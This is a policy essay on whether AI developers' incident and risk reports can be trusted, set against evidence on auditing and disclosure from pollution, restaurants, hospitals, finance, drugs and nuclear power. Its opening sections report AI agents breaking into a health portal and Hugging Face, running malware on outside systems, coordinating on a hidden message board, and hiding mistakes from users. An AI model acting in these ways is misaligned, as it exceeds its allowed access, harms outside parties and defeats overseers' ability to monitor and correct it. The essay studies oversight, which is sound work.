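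The Medicare case is arguably the most worrying of the four because the agent's task was so ordinary. In its August report, OpenAI described the Hugging Face incident as "an outlier scenario" that depended on impossible test questions, very persistent models and messages between agents. Two weeks earlier, its security team had recorded the Medicare case, in which an agent broke into a health portal while researching public spending. That agent also lacked the usual safeguards, so customers of OpenAI's products did not face quite the same risk. But readers of the August report would have found the word "outlier" less reassuring if they had known about the break-in.

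### Unforeseen, understated or unreported

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about Anthropic's open internet connection, so no honest report could have disclosed it. But Anthropic could have described how it checked that its test environments were sealed, and an expert might then have noticed that there was no real check. An external review would probably have missed both this problem and the gap in the biological weapons filters. The same is partly true of OpenAI, whose agents used software flaws unknown to the software's developer.

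Understatement is harder to establish, because it requires showing that a company had reason to say something stronger. In the best example, OpenAI said in its July 21 announcement that its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment". An internal team had seen agents reach the internet in late May, and on July 5 responders had found that agents controlled part of the environment. OpenAI later said that leaders responsible for incidents did not know about the message board, or understand its importance, when they dealt with the July 5 alert. The announcement misinformed readers, but if OpenAI's account is right, the cause may have been poor communication inside the company rather than an intention to deceive.

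The same announcement said that OpenAI's security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was accurate but incomplete, because the team connected the activity to Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the incident. By then, Hugging Face's investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face might well have identified OpenAI as the source without help, so OpenAI had less freedom to stay silent than its prompt announcement suggests.

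The most serious failures concern problems that OpenAI knew about but had not yet reported. On September 16 it published six accounts of misbehaviour by its models, together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a policy on future disclosures. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI had discovered one of these cases on August 9, 38 days before publication, another on July 9 (69 days before), and several on May 25 (114 days before). The July case involved models that hid their mistakes from users during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, which would have interested anyone deciding whether to rely on that model.

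OpenAI said it had treated the wiki incident as misalignment, similar to behaviour it had already disclosed, and the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts this distinction as real, because the break-in had security consequences for another company. But OpenAI chose each incident's category, and that choice largely determined whether the public heard about it. OpenAI also complained that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, although OpenAI had signed the European Code of Practice.

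Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that European rules require developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, or within two days for the worst. The European Commission confirmed it had received a report on the wiki but would not say when. After the Hugging Face incident, two members of the US Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover these events.

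The new framework should shorten some delays. Information Age reports that OpenAI promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Cases that affect other organisations go on a slower track, and Tom's Hardware suggests that this is why the Medicare breach was missing from the six reports. It is reasonable to delay publishing a flaw that the victim hasn't fixed, but that can't explain why OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell the victim. The slower track also means that the incidents of most interest to the public may take the longest to appear.

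### Evidence in the companies' favour

Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence for trusting developers' reports. Two of the organisations its models had attacked had noticed nothing, and Anthropic could probably have kept the attacks secret. It published unflattering details, including that Opus 4.7 had reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and that malicious software written by Mythos 5 had run on 15 outside systems. Andrew Freedman and Gillian Hadfield, who support a bill for independent verification of AI companies, credited both Anthropic and OpenAI for coming forward. But they also pointed out, in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), that no independent institution would have found the incidents if the companies had said nothing.

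OpenAI's announcement also made Anthropic's disclosure easier. A rival had admitted something worse nine days earlier, so Anthropic's disclosure was less embarrassing and could emphasise how its own case differed. This is a benefit of public incident reports. Anthropic might not have searched its records that summer if OpenAI had told only Hugging Face and a regulator.

OpenAI's technical report of August 26 was detailed and often unflattering. It is the source for the missed warnings in May, June and July, and OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period was enough to study how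 the agents behaved during the attack, but it excluded the weeks in which OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs and carried on. Readers have only OpenAI's account of those weeks. Evaluators embedded in the company could have examined them without being asked.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). This is evidence against decoupling, because shelving a flagship release is expensive and the reason given was the kind of misbehaviour that had caused the summer's incidents.

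This was a single decision, made when OpenAI was under more scrutiny than ever, and another embarrassing incident could have hurt the company more than the delay. By November, OpenAI had also published a system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The public learned of the decision from a newspaper, and it would be better evidence that OpenAI's reports are credible if the company had published the results of the failed tests itself, so that readers could compare them with the results for the model it released.

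### Why candid companies look worse

Counts of reported incidents are a poor way to compare developers. Suppose one company has 10 incidents in a year and finds and publishes eight of them, while another has 40 and publishes four. The second company has four times as many incidents but looks twice as safe. If customers and politicians punished the first company for its higher count, they would give both companies a reason to search less.

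OpenAI and Anthropic account for all the incidents in the table partly because they searched their records and published what they found. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months after they happened. A developer with no known incidents might have better safeguards, or it might not have searched its records. Aviation regulators have long dealt with a similar problem by protecting people who report their own mistakes.

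Companies could make their incident counts more useful by saying how thoroughly they searched, as Anthropic did when it gave the number of runs it had reviewed and the kind of behaviour it was looking for. OpenAI said that its six reports were neither a complete list nor a guide to how often models misbehave, as NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* notes. That caution is correct, but readers still cannot tell whether the six are most of the incidents OpenAI knows about or a tiny fraction.

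The cases are also a biased sample of the companies' earlier reports, because they include only occasions when something went wrong. Developers made many other reassuring statements in 2026 that no incident has contradicted, and some of these were surely right. Four incidents from two companies are too few to estimate how often system cards mislead. The dates do support the narrower conclusion that, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI repeatedly knew about misbehaviour by its models for weeks or months before the public did.

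## What experiments show about disclosure and auditing

Four incidents can't show how often AI developers' reports mislead, or whether a different auditor or rule would have produced better ones. Researchers have studied such questions in other industries. In a randomised experiment, they choose companies at random to follow a new rule and compare them with the rest. In a natural experiment, a law or a bureaucratic delay divides the companies into groups. These groups may also differ in other ways, so the results are less certain.

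### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether these reports were true and whether hiring auditors differently would improve them.

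The scheme already required auditors to have relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports. But the plants chose their own auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the readings they reported. The regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely reviewed them.

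The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed audit system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. In the reformed system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits called back-checks, typically ten days after the original visit.

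In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same. Late in that year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

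### How the auditors' reports changed

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys. They placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Auditors had apparently invented figures low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention. They also overstated the dust from some very clean plants, perhaps because inventing a figure was cheaper than measuring one.

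Under the old system, the auditors reported about 85% of readings across eight air and water pollutants as within the limit, while the colleges found about 56%. If the auditors' errors all favoured the plants, about one in three of their "compliant" readings was false. The reform cut the gap from 29 percentage points to 5. On the same assumption, about one in twelve "compliant" readings would then be false, so a regulator could reasonably act on the auditors' reports after the reform but not before it.

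Audit firms working under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the reformed group. The improvement therefore can't have come only from recruiting more honest auditors. It also can't have come only from auditors having more money, because they could have spent the extra income on better work at all their plants.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they couldn't measure the effect of each. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much readings vary) when accuracy pay began in the second year. This suggests that the pay helped, although it began at every plant in the reformed group at the same time. Tentative evidence suggests that the risk of a check also mattered, because auditors at plants under the old system were more accurate when the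 colleges had recently checked another of their clients.

The researchers argue that the parts of the reform depended on one another. If auditors had been paid more but not checked, they could have continued to invent readings. If the colleges had checked readings but plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still have won business. METR's refusal to take fees from AI companies therefore matches only part of the reform that worked in Gujarat. The companies still choose their assessors, and a further step would be for a second body to repeat a random sample of the assessors' tests.

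### Whether the plants polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants. Their main comparison excluded plants that were also in a separate experiment on inspections. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

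The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases where it found pollution of up to 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where it found more than ten times the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from a true report and little reason to change.

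The average also depends heavily on a few plants with extreme readings. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They thought the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had histories of violations and other samples from them were also bad. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300.

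Two years may be too short to see how people would adapt. For example, the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors. Auditors in both groups also arranged visits in advance, so plants could run their cleaning equipment just for the audit. About 30% of plants filed no report in a given year, and under the old system the dirtiest plants seem to have been especially likely not to.

The results apply best to claims that someone can check by repeating a measurement. For example, an engineering college can sample the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. An AI assessor could similarly repeat a test or check whether a filter was running, but could not confirm by measurement that the risk of catastrophe is "low".

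### Self-reported toxic releases

Since 1987, the United States has required many factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions in the inventory with concentrations measured at EPA monitors. Plants had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar reductions.

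A monitor picks up chemicals from every nearby source, and its readings change with the wind, so a mismatch between a plant's report and the readings doesn't show that the plant misreported. But if many plants truthfully reported large falls in emissions, the air around them should usually have become cleaner.

De Marchi and Hamilton also looked for signs of invented numbers. In many collections of figures that range from very small to very large, low first digits are much more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a figure starts with the digit *d*:

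P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30% of figures should start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who make up numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. De Marchi and Hamilton expected the plants' own reports to have mostly low first digits where the monitor readings did.

This test can't detect every false report. If every plant reported exactly half its true emissions, the first digits would still follow Benford's law, because multiplying all the figures by the same number preserves the pattern. Researchers would need the air monitors to detect the understatement. A test for suspicious numbers in AI reports would have the same weakness, and most system cards contain too few comparable figures to run one.

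Self-reported data can also become more accurate. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014) used Benford's law to study lead reports around a major 2001 change in EPA rules. But *Validity and Self-Reported Data*, a survey of methods, notes that social scientists use self-reported data widely and have made few attempts to check it.

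### Mine safety in financial reports

An accurate report may not change what a company does. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, created an unusually good opportunity to study this. It required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public, so any change in safety would have to come from drawing investors' attention to them.

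Christensen, Liu and colleagues (2016) compared mines whose owners had to report to the SEC with mines whose owners did not. Their working paper covered 151 registered owners, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. At the registered owners' mines, safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, relative to the other mines. The registered owners' mines also became less productive, so the extra safety may have cost the owners money.

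Investors seem to have noticed the reports. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an earlier version of the research, looked at "imminent danger" orders, which inspectors issue for the most urgent hazards. When a company disclosed one, its value fell by an average of 0.39%. In a conference version, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues concluded that the financial reports had probably made investors more aware of safety records that were already public.

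The mines were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the comparison can't fully rule out that owners registered with the SEC faced other pressures in the same years. But manipulated reporting can't easily explain the results for citations, because government inspectors issue them.

This suggests that where a company reports bad news can matter as much as whether it reports it. Anthropic's statement to investors that it had met its threshold for automated research may have reached people who would never open a system card. But investors would find it harder to respond to AI safety disclosures than to mining ones, because two mines' citations are easier to compare than two developers' descriptions of catastrophic risk.

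### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Starting in January 1998, the county required restaurants to display their hygiene inspection results as a letter grade in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but restaurants hadn't had to show customers the results.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied the introduction of restaurant hygiene grades using inspection records, hospital admissions and tax data on restaurants' revenue. They estimated that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's hygiene score had no effect on its revenue before the grades were introduced, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B.

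The change also tested the theory of unravelling. Some cities within the county took months to adopt the rule. Until then, restaurant owners there could choose whether to display the grade cards that inspectors gave them. Hygiene scores rose almost as much where display was voluntary as where it was compulsory. Grossman's theory would explain this, since customers who saw no card would assume a bad grade. But Jin and Leslie point out that owners may have expected display to become compulsory soon. By the end of 1998, 80% of the restaurants in their sample were in cities that had adopted the rule.

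After restaurant hygiene grades became public, hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20%. Fewer sick people would be good evidence that kitchens were cleaner, whereas higher grades could also mean that inspectors had become more generous once a low grade could drive customers away.

That finding is now in serious doubt. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) collected more data for *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades began. Illness then fell sharply across southern California. When the researchers applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. In a working paper, Ho and colleagues also criticised the original study for omitting one of the most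 common causes of food poisoning and for covering too few years.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. But they acknowledged that the difference was clear only against central and northern California, and was not significant against the rest of the south. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) asked in the title of their response whether the grades had "immediately" reduced illness by 20% "across all of Southern California". The grades would have needed roughly that effect to explain the figures, and the end of the outbreak is a simpler explanation.

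The grades may still have worked, because a few outbreaks cause most of the hospital admissions, and Ho and colleagues found that better methods could have missed even a large effect. There is good evidence that customers paid attention to the grades and weaker evidence that kitchens became cleaner. Inspectors may be part of the problem. The Transparency Policy Project (2015) reports that earlier research by Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

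New York's experience is somewhat more encouraging. After the city introduced restaurant letter grades, its salmonella infection rate fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state between 2011 and 2015, compared with the previous five years. Food Safety News reported this finding, from research by Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg, in *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018). That would add up to a relative fall of about 24% over five years. But this is one city, and other things could have changed there at the same time.

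### A promise without penalties

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

The Responsible Care programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 recommended practices. The codes told companies to keep reducing their waste but didn't say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the results, signed by the company's chief executive. No outsider had to check them. The association could expel members, but at the time of King and Lenox's study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), it had never expelled one for failing to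 meet the requirements.

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory to follow 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility with others of similar size that made similar products.

The companies that joined tended to be large and well known, and dirtier than others in their part of the industry. They didn't improve faster than non-members. In some statistical models they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it hadn't helped.

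During the same decade, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A member of Responsible Care could have published a truthful chart of falling emissions and credited the programme, and readers would have had no way of knowing that non-members were doing at least as well. Similarly, when an AI company reports that its new model is safer than its last one, readers can't judge whether the company's safety policy caused the improvement unless they know what happened at companies without such a policy.

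King and Lenox thought some companies had joined Responsible Care for protection. Membership made careful and careless companies look alike, and a member that had an accident could argue that it had followed accepted practice. Michael Power's criticism of audits that check procedures rather than results also applies here, though Responsible Care didn't require even that kind of audit.

Their evidence has weaknesses, several of which they discuss. The emissions figures came from the companies themselves. If members reported more carefully than non-members, they would have looked dirtier than they were. If members also overstated their emissions in 1990, their slower progress might only mean they had less left to clean up. The models explained little of the variation in companies' progress, and they didn't cover accidents or worker safety, where Responsible Care might have done more good.

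By 2002 Responsible Care had changed. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to the criticism by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal government report had credited the research with directly helping the programme to improve.

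AI developers' safety frameworks resemble the original codes in some ways. The companies write their own goals, decide whether they have met them and rarely face a penalty if they haven't. One important difference is that California bans large developers from making false statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Responsible Care suggests that adopting a framework is weak evidence of good conduct, particularly if an entire industry adopts one after a scandal.

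### Hospital report cards

Publishing accurate results can also make things worse. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove and three other economists, compared elderly heart patients in these states with those elsewhere and found that these report cards had led hospitals and surgeons to favour healthier patients. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, but overall the report cards raised the cost of treatment and left patients worse off, especially the sickest.

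Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 patients who each have a 1% chance of dying and 20 who each have a 10% chance. The expected death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon turns away half of the high-risk patients, the rate falls to 2%, although the surgery is no better and ten people have lost an operation they may have needed. The states adjusted the published rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can notice risks that the adjustment leaves out.

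The economists studied only the first few years of the report cards. Hospitals might later have used them to find and correct poor surgery, and the states might have improved their adjustments. Leslie, who had studied the restaurant grades, warned of a similar danger in grading American health insurance plans, which might change their behaviour "to get the best grade" even if the criteria weren't ideal for patients (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005).

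In both cases, the report measures something different from what the public wants. Patients want surgeons who would give them the best chance of survival, but the report card measures deaths among the patients a surgeon agreed to treat. Publishing the measure more widely or auditing it more carefully wouldn't fix this. An auditor could confirm every reported death rate in New York without discovering how many patients the surgeons had turned away.

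### Whether readers believe an audited report

Accounting researchers have tested how outside assurance affects the credibility of sustainability reports, in which companies describe their environmental and social record. In one experiment, Kristy Hodge, Nava Subramaniam and Jenny Stewart (2009) varied whether a report came with assurance, the level of assurance and who provided it. Readers considered the information more reliable when the report came with assurance. They were most confident when a large accounting firm, rather than a specialist consultancy, had given a relatively high level of assurance.

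This shows that assurance can make people believe a report, but it doesn't show that the report deserves belief. The auditors in Gujarat were outsiders with certificates and relevant degrees, and about a third of the readings they reported as compliant were probably false. A reader who trusted a report because it was audited could have been misled. The regulator, which knew the market better, ignored the reports.

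Public opinion surveys have a similar limitation. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that more than half of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, as did more than half of the AI experts it surveyed. These answers show that AI companies can't rely on the public's goodwill, but respondents were judging the companies in general, and few are likely to have read a system card. If confidence rose next year, the cause could be more reliable reports or more effective advertising.

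Researchers also know little about how people interpret much simpler disclosures. Kim and Martin (2021) make this point about regulators' ratings in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, using restaurant hygiene as their example. A diner who sees a B might think the kitchen is slightly imperfect or that it is dangerous. A reader of an AI risk report has even less to go on when interpreting "very low".

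An experiment on system cards could test whether an outside review makes readers' beliefs about a model more accurate, not just more favourable. Researchers could give one group of readers a developer's card, give another group the same card with an outside review, and ask both to predict how the model would do on tests that neither document described. If the second group predicted better, the review would have informed them, but if they were only more confident, it would have merely reassured them. The researchers could also remove a bad result from some cards to see whether any readers noticed.

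### What the successful cases had in common

In the cases where disclosure or auditing seems to have worked, people could compare the results, someone could act on them, someone checked their accuracy, and the companies didn't choose or pay the checkers. The table shows how closely each case fits this pattern.

| Case | What people could compare | Who could act on it | Who checked, and who chose them | What happened |
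|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | Readings against a legal limit | A regulator that distrusted them | Auditors chosen and paid by the plants | Many false reports |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Readings against a legal limit | A regulator that could close plants | Randomly assigned auditors, with back-checks by colleges | More accurate reports, and less pollution from the dirtiest plants |
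| Mine safety | Citations and injuries | Investors | Government inspectors | Fewer citations and injuries, lower productivity |
| Los Angeles restaurants | Letter grades | Diners | County inspectors | Higher scores, disputed effect on illness |
| Responsible Care | Very little, since companies set their own targets | An association that had never expelled a member for falling short | Nobody outside the company | No faster improvement than at other companies |
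| Hospital report cards | Death rates | Patients and their doctors | State authorities | Sicker patients did worse |

King gives a similar list of what makes self-regulation effective. According to the Tuck School of Business article, successful programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and they evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often with help from third parties. He adds that they need a way to revise their rules as circumstances change.

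Only the Gujarat experiment directly tested a change in who chooses and pays the auditor, and it did so alongside other changes. The other cases differ in too many ways to show which feature matters most. Governments may also tend to publish comparable figures and send inspectors in industries where they were already determined to improve safety, and that determination would then explain some of the improvement.

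The most detailed evidence supports the need for someone who can act on a disclosure. In Gujarat, the reform made the reports that plants filed with the regulator more accurate, but pollution fell only among the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from accurate reporting. In Los Angeles, restaurants' revenue began to depend on hygiene only when customers could see the grade before walking in. An accurate AI risk report might similarly change little if the only people who understood it had no influence over the company.

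AI developers may find comparable measures the hardest condition to meet. OpenAI's o3 scored much higher on an easier version of a virology test than on a stricter one, so results reported under the same test name may not be comparable. Developers could agree on a few tests with fixed instructions and let an outside body run them, much as Gujarat's colleges and auditors used the same procedures to sample the same chimneys.

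These conditions aren't enough if companies can improve their figures without improving what the figures are meant to measure. The hospital report cards had comparable figures, interested readers and state oversight, but they failed the sickest patients because surgeons could lower their death rates by choosing whom to treat.

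## How finance, medicines, nuclear power and aviation make safety reports reliable

The Gujarat reform combined several rules, and older industries do the same on a much larger scale. Investors, doctors, airline passengers and people who live near reactors depend on reports they cannot check themselves. These industries have found different ways to make those reports believable, often after a disaster, and all have had failures.

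### Company accounts

A company whose shares trade in the United States reports to investors every quarter and publishes full accounts every year. Managers write the accounts using rules they did not choose. An outside audit firm, paid by the company, then tests samples of transactions, confirms balances with banks and customers, and gives its opinion on whether the yearly accounts are fairly stated.

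Enron, an energy trader in Houston, had all of this in place, but it used partnerships, some run by its own finance chief, to keep debts and losses off its books. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other work, so it had a lot to lose by objecting. In August 2001 a vice-president, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman about the accounting. He asked the company's usual law firm to look into it, but not to second-guess the accounting. In November, Enron cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million. It went bankrupt in December, and Andersen collapsed the following year.

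Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A company's chief executive and chief financial officer must now personally certify its reports to investors, and an executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. Outside directors hire the auditor, and auditors can't sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The law also bans retaliation against employees who report fraud. Once Anthropic's shares are trading, its chief executive will have to certify its annual report under these rules, including anything the report says about AI risk. The requirement won't cover the company's separate risk reports.

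### Who inspects the auditors

The act also created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. Its inspectors select individual audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB is the only American regulator with inspection powers that must publish a report on every inspection, according to former PCAOB lawyer George Kramer's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

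Inspectors found serious gaps in the evidence in 26% of the audits they examined at the four biggest firms in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Flook (2026) reports 2025 rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, the next two firms. Across firms of all sizes, inspectors found problems in 39% of audits in 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025).

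The PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte that a gap in the evidence doesn't necessarily mean the accounts are wrong. METR reached the same kind of verdict on Anthropic's staff survey. Auditors work under detailed standards, face legal liability and have been inspected for two decades, yet many of their audits still have such gaps. AI assessors have none of these safeguards, and their assessments probably have such gaps at least as often.

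Kramer doubts that the big firms improved as much as the fall to 8% suggests. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%. Ernst & Young's rate dropped from 28% to 5% in a year. Kramer puts the odds of so large a drop by chance at about 1 in 6,000, based on a calculation that Claude did and he checked. Under President Trump, the Securities and Exchange Commission has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Kramer suspects that the board or the commission removed findings from some reports before publication, though he concedes this is speculation. The PCAOB might also have picked easier audits to inspect. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the law keeps the process confidential. An official inspector of AI assessors could leave them with the same doubt.

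The PCAOB treats criticism of a firm's general quality controls differently, and can publish it only if the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG. In March 2026 the PCAOB (2026) released withheld parts of an earlier report because a firm had missed that deadline. A contract between an AI developer and an assessor could include a similar rule for criticism of how the company manages risk, such as a safety team that is too small. The rule would work badly for a flaw in a biological weapons filter, because publishing the flaw is most dangerous while it is unfixed.

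### Reports on medicines

Drug companies write the closest equivalent of Anthropic's risk reports. The company selling a medicine sends regulators a periodic benefit-risk evaluation report, in many countries every six months for at least the first two years after approval and less often later. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline E2C (R2) on periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER)* (2013) sets out an international format. Companies count reporting periods from the medicine's first approval anywhere in the world, so that regulators in different countries can review the same information. They have 70 days after the cut-off date to submit a report covering six or 12 months, and 90 days for longer periods, compared with Anthropic's limit of 30 days.

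The format has 19 sections, plus appendices. The company lists what it or a regulator has done for safety reasons since the last report, such as stopping a trial. It estimates how many patients have taken the medicine, which helps regulators judge whether 50 cases of liver damage is a lot. It also marks each possible new risk, called a signal, as new, ongoing or closed, and adds important information that arrived after the cut-off date. In the last sections, the company weighs the risks against the benefits and proposes any changes.

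Two of these rules would be particularly useful in AI reports. One requires the company to complete every section and state where it has nothing to report. A developer with a bad result would then have to disclose it or write something false, and couldn't leave readers to guess why a test was missing.

The other is the list of signals. If OpenAI staff had opened a signal when they first saw agents using a software store as a message board, it would have stayed on the list until someone gave a reason for closing it.

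Drug companies report urgent news separately from the periodic report. In the United States, they must report any side effect that is both serious and unexpected within 15 days of hearing about it.

From 2001 to 2007, GlaxoSmithKline left data on its diabetes drug Avandia out of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including data from two studies it had started because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart. In 2012 it agreed to plead guilty to failing to report the data and to pay $242.6 million for that offence, according to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*. The full $3 billion settlement, most of which concerned other conduct, was a record for a drug company, but Avandia had brought in around the same amount in 2006 alone.

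Outsiders warned about Avandia before prosecutors did. In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and a colleague combined 42 trials and estimated that the drug raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%. They could do this largely because GlaxoSmithKline had put its trial results online to settle a lawsuit about a different drug. The FDA restricted Avandia in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after a new review of a large trial found no such increase. The company's omission of data was an offence whether or not the drug was dangerous, because regulators needed the data to find out. AI laws could likewise punish a developer for withholding a test result without proof that the model was unsafe.

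Regulators also check the records from which companies compile these reports. In early 2025, FDA inspectors spent almost four weeks at the American branch of Novo Nordisk, which sells the diabetes and weight-loss drug semaglutide. According to the FDA's warning letter, *Novo Nordisk Inc* (2026), the company's written procedures let staff discard a case if the person reporting it thought the drug wasn't the cause. For this reason, staff rejected the case of a patient disabled by a stroke. They also discarded a report of a death because the file supposedly didn't identify the patient, but the inspectors found the identifying details in the original records. A report of suicidal thoughts took 58 days to reach the FDA.

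Novo Nordisk discovered in April 2024 that it was wrongly discarding cases and marked the problem as resolved that December, but the faulty definition was still in its procedures when the inspectors arrived. The company attributed the error to a rule that was acceptable in other countries but not in the United States. Careful readers of its periodic reports could not have found the missing cases, because staff had removed them earlier. Nor could they have found the gap in Anthropic's filters by reading its reports. However, the FDA took 13 months after the inspection to issue its letter, and developers can release and replace several generations of AI models in that time.

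### Nuclear power

American nuclear plants must phone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour of declaring an emergency and within four or eight hours of many less serious events. They must also send a written report on most of these within 60 days. The NRC publishes the reports and stations inspectors at every plant. Its rules list the kinds of event that must be reported, so a plant can't avoid a report by putting an event in a different category. OpenAI, by contrast, could choose the category when it treated one incident as misalignment and another as a security breach.

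Britain also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a plant is safe enough to operate in a particular way. The operator writes the case and reviews all of it about every ten years. The regulator examines it and can withhold permission to proceed. The numbered claims in Anthropic's risk reports take much the same form, but nobody outside Anthropic has to accept them before the company proceeds.

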